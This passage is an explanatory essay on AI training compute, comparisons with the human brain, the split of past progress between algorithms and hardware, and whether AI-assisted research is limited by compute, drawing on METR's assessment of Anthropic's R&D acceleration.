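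IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes the training that follows pre-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" still allows for larger training runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable.

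| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Human lifetime, brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ |
| Brain-sized network, one-second trials | 10³⁰ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

GPT-3.5 passed the central figure for a human lifetime in 2022, and it was nowhere near human level. GPT-6 Astra has exceeded the high figure by a factor of nearly ten. So having less arithmetic than a growing brain performs doesn't explain why today's models fail at things people manage, such as learning a job from a few weeks of experience. Sutskever weighed the two remaining explanations, that people may have a better way of learning or a head start from evolution.

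The brain-sized anchors are still well out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ in a little over four years and to 10³⁶ in about thirteen, if developers could find enough money, chips and electricity.

### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Yudkowsky's objection to all this is that the resources the brain uses are little guide to what a different design would need. He used the brain's 20 watts to make this point about running an AI, and it applies at least as well to training one. Evolution used its 10⁴¹ FLOP on a blind search. An engineer who understands the problem would search differently, and has no reason to expect the amount of computation needed to be the same as evolution's, or even related to it.

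Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in late 2021 that he used Cotra's framework mainly to put bounds on the answer. One can ask, without believing that AI will resemble a brain, how much compute would probably be enough if researchers found nothing better than current methods. If they did find a better design, human-level AI would arrive sooner than forecast, so the forecast would err by being too late.

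Carlsmith explains the same idea with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge and counts 100,000 bricks in the only existing one learns that 100,000 is enough, but not how few would do. Paul Christiano, one of the report's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a machine that had to do everything a person can do would need nearly as much computing power as the brain, or more.

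The reply works well for running an AI but is much weaker for training one. The computation a brain performs in a human lifetime isn't a safe upper bound for training, because a baby inherits the results of evolution and a new neural network doesn't. The computation performed by evolution, put at 10⁴¹ FLOP, might be a safe bound, but it is useless for planning because a billion of the assumed chips would need about 800 million years to perform it. The anchors in between depend on how neural networks learn, and Yudkowsky was right that biology reveals little about that.

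Today's models also support him in one respect, because they have gained broad abilities with far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. Kimi K3 has only about one weight for every 35 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, yet it can write software and answer questions on far more subjects than any one person can. A weight may not be equivalent to a synapse, though, and the model can't do everything a person can.

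### Energy

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its power capacity is about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as 55 million brains use at 20 watts each. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

How that compares with brains depends entirely on which estimate of the brain is right:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Brains that the data center equals | More energy-efficient per operation |
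|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million | Data center, 2.5 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | Brain, 40 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | Brain, 4,000 times |

The popular claim that brains are thousands of times as efficient as computers therefore holds only if one of the higher estimates is right, at least when comparing arithmetic on fully used chips. Memory also affects the comparison. If each of the 500 chips in the illustration draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they draw a megawatt. If they run a single copy of the network, that copy uses 50,000 times as much power as a brain. If they ran 20,000 copies at full speed, each would use 50 watts.

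By any estimate, training a model takes far more energy than a brain uses. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. At the New Carlisle data center's efficiency, a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes at least 220 gigawatt-hours, about 42,000 times as much. The actual figure would be higher because chips never run at their full rated speed throughout. But a company uses that energy only once per model, however many copies it then runs.

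## How much past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Researchers compare algorithms with hardware by converting both into compute. Suppose an old training method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a language model to a certain loss, and a new method needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because the old one needs three times as much compute to reach the same loss. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the network, the training procedure, the division of compute between model size and amount of text, and in some studies the choice of training text.

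In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain from a new algorithm as a function of training compute, f(C). Training the new algorithm with compute C / f(C) gives the same performance as training the old one with C. Earlier studies usually treated f as a fixed number, so a threefold gain on a small model would also be threefold on a huge one. Much of the disagreement about past progress comes from that assumption.

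### Two early measurements

Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early measurement of algorithmic progress in 2020, for image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months, as reported by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithms therefore improved faster than chips would have if chip performance had doubled every two years, which would have been a gain of about 11-fold over the same period.

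The estimate for language models is much larger. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. Because these gains multiply, it is fairest to compare them in factors of ten. Algorithms supplied 4.3 factors and compute supplied 7, so algorithms account for 38% of the combined gain.

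More compute doesn't necessarily mean better hardware, since a company can also buy more chips or run them for longer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys for training grows about 1.3-fold a year. If that rate held for all eleven years, the growth divides up roughly like this:

| Source of growth, 2012–2023 | Multiple | Factors of ten |
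|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 22,000 | 4.3 |
| More computing per dollar | 18 | 1.3 |
| More dollars | 560,000 | 5.7 |

So most of the added compute came from bigger budgets. This fits the view that computing power matters, but it suggests that developers mostly needed money to buy more chips, rather than improvements in the chips themselves.

The figure of 22,000 may also be too high. Developers with the most compute tend to use the newest methods, so a statistical comparison of published models can easily attribute to the methods some of the gains that came from compute. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

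### Taking a transformer apart

If algorithms really improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to identify the changes responsible. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find them, replacing one part of a system with an older version and measuring how much worse the system got. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

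| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A training procedure that adapts the size of each weight's correction | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each token's position in the text | 1.44 |
| A newer formula for the step after each unit's sum | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for making corrections smaller as training goes on | under 1.05 |

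The gains from separate components also didn't multiply. When they reverted four components together to get something like the 2017 transformer, they expected a 3.55-fold difference from the separate results but found only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

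They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that was the main design for language before 2017. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Estimates from other studies suggest further gains of about twofold from mixture-of-experts models, threefold from better text and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, and the figure of 22,000 is about 290 times larger than that.

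A team at the University of Chicago's XLab got similar results with a larger model, a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that three widely used improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, does the same calculation as before but moves less data.

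### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor of 290 could come from algorithms whose advantage increases with scale. Suppose that, in some convenient unit of compute, the part of the loss that training can remove is C^(−0.05) for an old algorithm and C^(−0.06) for a new one. To match the old algorithm, the new one needs an amount of compute C′ for which C′^(−0.06) = C^(−0.05). That makes C′ = C^(5/6), and the gain is:

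f(C) = C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

- At C = 10⁶, the old algorithm's removable loss is 0.50. The new one reaches 0.50 with 10⁵, a tenfold gain.
- At C = 10¹², the old algorithm's removable loss is 0.25. The new one reaches 0.25 with 10¹⁰, a hundredfold gain.

No new algorithm was invented between the two cases. If C grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the gain grows by 27% a year. Comparing each year's models with the old algorithm would therefore show steady algorithmic progress even if nobody invented a new algorithm.

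They found this pattern by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text. The loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and they estimate about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. By contrast, the older and newer transformers had nearly equal exponents (0.089 and 0.093), so the refinements since 2017 gave roughly the same small gain at every size they tested.

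The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. They calculated this benefit from Hoffmann's published formula instead of training models. It is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, where following either advice leads to fairly similar models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, it is 3.7-fold, and at 10²⁴ it would be nearly 18-fold. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

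At the 2023 budget, these are the pieces of the total:

| Change | Gain | Share of factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in all, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. So algorithms outpaced hardware for companies with large budgets, but perhaps not for people training small models at home.

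### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large, and when extrapolating that far, a small error in an exponent causes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With a less careful way of making the same change, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

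The total is therefore close to unknown, and the figure of 22,000 lies within the narrower range. But the scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs. A more serious worry is that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. With equal effort, the LSTMs might have done better, which would shrink the gap.

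Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, has different totals because it discusses an earlier version of the paper. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers.

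Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues underrated mixture-of-experts models by giving them a constant twofold gain over dense models. Two other studies found that the gain increases with compute, but one put it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at twentyfold at only 10²⁰. If sevenfold is right and the gains multiply, the total gain for 2023 rises from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold, and the scale-dependent share rises to 97%.

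DeepSeek-V3 combines a mixture of experts with compressed keys and values and low-precision arithmetic, and it shows how much GPU time such changes can save in training a large model. Josephson points out that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

### The choice of reference

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains bigger mixture-of-experts transformers every year and changes nothing else. Its algorithms improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with dense transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold gain. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with dense transformers shows whether the company's researchers have recently found better algorithms.

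How misleading this is depends on who is measuring. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new method with the one they were using a few months earlier. A company that did this would count the advantage of transformers once, when it adopted them, and wouldn't add to it as its budget grew. If Davidson is right, the problem distorts companies' private estimates of algorithmic progress much less than it distorts historical studies that start in 2012. Those private estimates would be far better evidence, but the companies mostly don't publish them.

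### Better text and bigger machines

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

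In 2019 the training text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could use scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model. Such filtering probably helps small models most, because they can't hold much and have to learn from the best pages. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was better not to filter at all. If so, data filtering helps less at larger scales, while transformers help more, and the estimate of a 12-fold gain may be too high for the largest models.

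Patel and Han think work on model design was useful mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, the corrections made during training can become far too large or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and training can slow drastically. A change that prevents these problems may save no compute on a small model that would have trained well anyway. Such a change adds little to measured compute-equivalent gain, even though the company couldn't use its new hardware without it.

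On long texts, for example, the original transformer used memory so heavily that the arithmetic units were almost idle, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post. A 2019 design in which all the attention heads share one set of keys and values made longer texts practical but gave slightly worse answers. In the XLab tests, this design gave no gain in training because the models were too small to have the problem it solves.

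### Measuring ability instead of loss

All this work on loss leaves open how much algorithms have improved what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test, much as a chess rating compares players who have never met. They then described each model's capability with this formula:

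capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the compute used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of everything else, including data. Families of models that share one recipe and differ only in size gave an estimated average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much compute. So the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, compared with the usual estimate of threefold.

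Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so algorithms and data supplied a little over half of the progress and compute supplied the other 0.25 units. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply that much, which is close to its actual growth, so the estimates are at least consistent.

These estimates are very uncertain, though. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimated yearly improvement in algorithms was fourfold for one family and twentyfold for another, and the full range was from 1 to 50. A lower estimate of k makes compute seem to help less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Algorithms and data accounted for a fifth of the improvement at one end of the range and nine tenths at the other. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that algorithms help equally at every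 scale, because they had too little data to test this.

### The compute behind the inventions

An algorithm that helps only on big machines could still take little compute to discover. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute that each original paper reported for its experiments. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, about one 25-millionth of the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra. About half of the 36 took no more compute than training GPT-2. A quarter took almost none, because they did the same arithmetic faster, so researchers could check them without training a model.

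Among algorithmic improvements that needed significant compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than computing per dollar, which rose 1.3-fold a year, so researchers have been spending more money on each improvement.

These totals leave out failed ideas and early trials that never reached a paper, and later work by other teams to check that an invention still helped on larger models. They also leave out inventions that closed laboratories kept secret. Discovery therefore took more than the totals show, perhaps much more. But the inventors had no particular reason to economize, and some could probably have made the same discovery with less.

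### Why old abilities get cheap

Prices give the most dramatic figures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

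Other estimates are lower or vary by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a harder one.

If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of a 13-fold fall, and the remaining factor of ten must come from something else. For running models, the gain from hardware has probably been somewhat larger than 1.3-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and communication. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

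Some of the fall in prices has nontechnical causes. Roodman and Bye found that prices drop at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. A commenter on their article adds that AI companies have been running at a loss, so low prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors.

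The 13-fold fall reflects catching up to existing abilities, not progress toward abilities that no model has yet. A company that wants to match an existing score knows it is possible and roughly how others did it. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, choose training text to suit the task, and leave out abilities that customers of a cheap model won't miss. None of this works for an ability that no model has. This is why estimates of catch-up progress can be very high. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the figure in its title, although a commenter there considers it an overestimate.

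New abilities also tend to be expensive to use at first. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for each time they use the model. Suppose a year of progress makes each token 13 times cheaper at a given quality, but a newly solvable problem takes 100 times as many tokens as last year's problems did. Each answer then costs nearly eight times as much as last year's answers.

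AI companies' budgets also suggest that better algorithms have not mainly replaced hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The companies have used the savings from better algorithms to train stronger models and serve more customers, and they have bought more chips as well.

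### What nobody has measured about reinforcement learning

Nearly all studies of algorithmic progress cover only pre-training, but some of the largest recent gains came from post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI based its leading models on GPT-4o for 18 months and improved them through post-training, mainly by using more compute for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pre-training losses were about the same, so a study that measured only loss would miss the rise in capability score from 127 to 149.

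According to one 2025 estimate, switching to reasoning models was worth about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Ho and colleagues found that capability began rising almost twice as fast in the spring of 2024, some months before reasoning models became common, so these models can't fully explain the acceleration. But their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

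Nobody has published a curve that shows how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, but there are reasons to expect the gain to grow. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. In 1,000 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in ten tries will produce about 100 successes to learn from, while a smaller model that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none. Forethought notes that small models also stop improving at much lower levels than large ones, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

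The contribution of reinforcement learning would be difficult to isolate in an experiment, because it comes last and its results depend on developers' earlier choices about text, model size and training. Its main value is probably in helping models with problems unlike those they practiced on, and there is no agreed way to measure this. It also blurs the division between hardware and algorithms, because its main effect has been to give developers another worthwhile way to use compute.

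Even progress in pre-training has become harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. One explanation is a burst of new algorithms, possibly found with the help of AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it more likely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research to a much larger supply of chips. On that account the jump came from both hardware and algorithms, but researchers can't work out how much each contributed from the losses alone. They would also need to know how much compute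 each model took and how well the older methods would have done with the same amount.

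## Whether new ideas can keep coming without more computing power

AI companies now use their own models for part of their research. This gives them far more research labor but no more chips for testing ideas. If labor can replace experiments, a company could keep finding better algorithms on the hardware it already has. Otherwise, most of the extra ideas will go untested until chips are available.

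### Labor, compute and the elasticity of substitution

Research takes labor to think of ideas and write the code that tests them, and compute to run the tests. The labor can come from people or from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a way to measure AI's contribution. If a company would be as happy keeping its AI systems as giving them up and having its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, then AI has increased its labor fourfold. This is different from having four times as many employees, because they would get in each other's way.

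The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists define it by how a cost-conscious company responds to prices. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and the company then uses 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on whichever has become cheaper. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the company spends a growing share on whichever has become more expensive because it can't easily replace it.

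A common formula for research effort is:

effort = (w × C^r + (1 − w) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) / s

C is research compute and L is labor, both as multiples of today's amounts. The weight of compute is w, and the elasticity is s. Suppose labor rises tenfold and compute stays the same.

- **Elasticity of 1.** The formula becomes a simple product known as Cobb–Douglas. With a weight of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, effort is L^0.55 × C^0.45, and it rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.
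- **Elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights.** Effort is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. However much labor the company adds, effort can never reach 2.
- **Elasticity of zero.** Effort is the smaller of the two inputs, so it doesn't rise at all. This is the bakery with more recipes than ovens.

The middle case is like a year-long project in which researchers spend six months thinking and writing code, and six months waiting for experiments to finish. If the researchers become ten times as fast, their part takes 0.6 months, but the experiments still take six. The project then takes 6.6 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast researchers would need at least six months. The elasticity would be higher only if researchers used the time they saved to reduce the number or size of the experiments they need, for example by choosing them more carefully.

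The table adds a case with an elasticity of 2 and equal weights.

| Elasticity | Effort with 2 times the labor | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three cases are nearly the same with twice the labor but differ enormously with 100 times as much. No company had experienced an increase that large when economists began trying to estimate the elasticity.

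### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. (An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in which better AI improves AI research, which produces still better AI.) They had fewer than 30 observations from 2014 to 2024, and only DeepMind's data cover the whole period. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. Then they looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

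The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. But a company that trains bigger AI models every year may also need bigger experiments, so a second model counts experiments nearly as large as the company's largest training runs. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labor alone achieves nothing.

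The two models disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls to a quarter, wages double, and the largest training run grows 100-fold. Compute is then eight times cheaper relative to wages. But an experiment the size of the largest run needs 100 times as much compute, so it costs 25 times as much as before, or 12.5 times as much relative to wages. If the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute, the price of compute suggests that it is substituting compute for labor because compute has become cheaper, while the cost of a frontier experiment suggests that it is paying more for compute because it can't do without it.

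Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but stable, this is less of a problem for the first model than for the second. In the second, the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, and it is hard to estimate the importance of something that never varies. The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs.

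The first model has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if the model is right.

The answer depends mostly on whether researchers can learn about a large model by experimenting on a small one. Barnett's list of inventions suggests they can, since about half of the inventions took no more compute than training GPT-2. Scale-dependent algorithms are evidence against this, because a small experiment may not show most of their benefit. Whitfill and Wu point out that being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size gives a company a thousand times as many experiments, but doesn't change the elasticity. Extrapolation would help to escape the bottleneck only if AI systems kept getting better at it.

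If the elasticity is below 1, any fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, as in the year-long project. Runaway progress would then be possible only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off runaway progress by themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time workers, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training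 compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' combined scale of test scores. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

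When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if METR's 80% estimate is right, AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

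Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI system, adds that METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months.

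If experiments won't run short of compute in 2027, that could be because Anthropic needs few extra chips or because it can get plenty. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI warns that within a few years they may hold so much of it that their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make chips. We can therefore infer little from the 2027 finding about a company whose supply has stopped growing.

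Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers advance faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving abilities. METR's independence and access make its judgment on whether compute limits research worth a good deal, but outsiders can't see the data behind it.

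### How much labor a doubling takes

If Anthropic's progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, its algorithms must be improving much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly what that requires. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute equally to progress, one unit each per year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as usual. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of the progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

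Labor is only one of the inputs that improve algorithms. If labor matters as much as research compute, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research effort grows with the square root of labor for a fixed amount of compute. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. A faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labor to maintain it. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times as much labor.

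Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for the tenfold figure. This is only weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and the tenfold figure assumes an elasticity of 1, which is the number in dispute. With an elasticity of 2, a much smaller increase in labor would be enough.

### Whether research compute did part of the work

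Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not rule out growth in research compute. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas worth testing, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to double its research compute.

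Tadepalli uses the Cobb–Douglas formula from the first example, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, and the formula's exponents imply that labor accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Barlark reports that, under this split, AI itself accounts for 44 percentage points of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, and the extra compute accounts for 36. The other 20% has other causes.

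The weak assumption is that each additional unit of research compute costs the same as the last. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips in a tight market or take them away from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Tadepalli also infers the amount of extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures for the chips it used.

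Some of METR's interviews support this view. One researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked, which takes chips to run them on.

METR may have meant to credit AI with the effects of the added compute, since Anthropic had no use for that compute until AI produced more ideas to test. That is a reasonable way to explain what happened at Anthropic, but it is wrong for predicting what would happen without more chips. In Tadepalli's model, doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort, but doubling labor alone raises it only 1.46-fold.

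Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which hold that progress can't speed up unless labor and compute both grow faster. Davidson reasons that labor has grown much faster and progress has roughly doubled, but compute hasn't grown faster. Tadepalli disputes this premise about compute. If Anthropic also increased its research compute faster than before, both inputs sped up, and even an elasticity of zero would allow faster progress.

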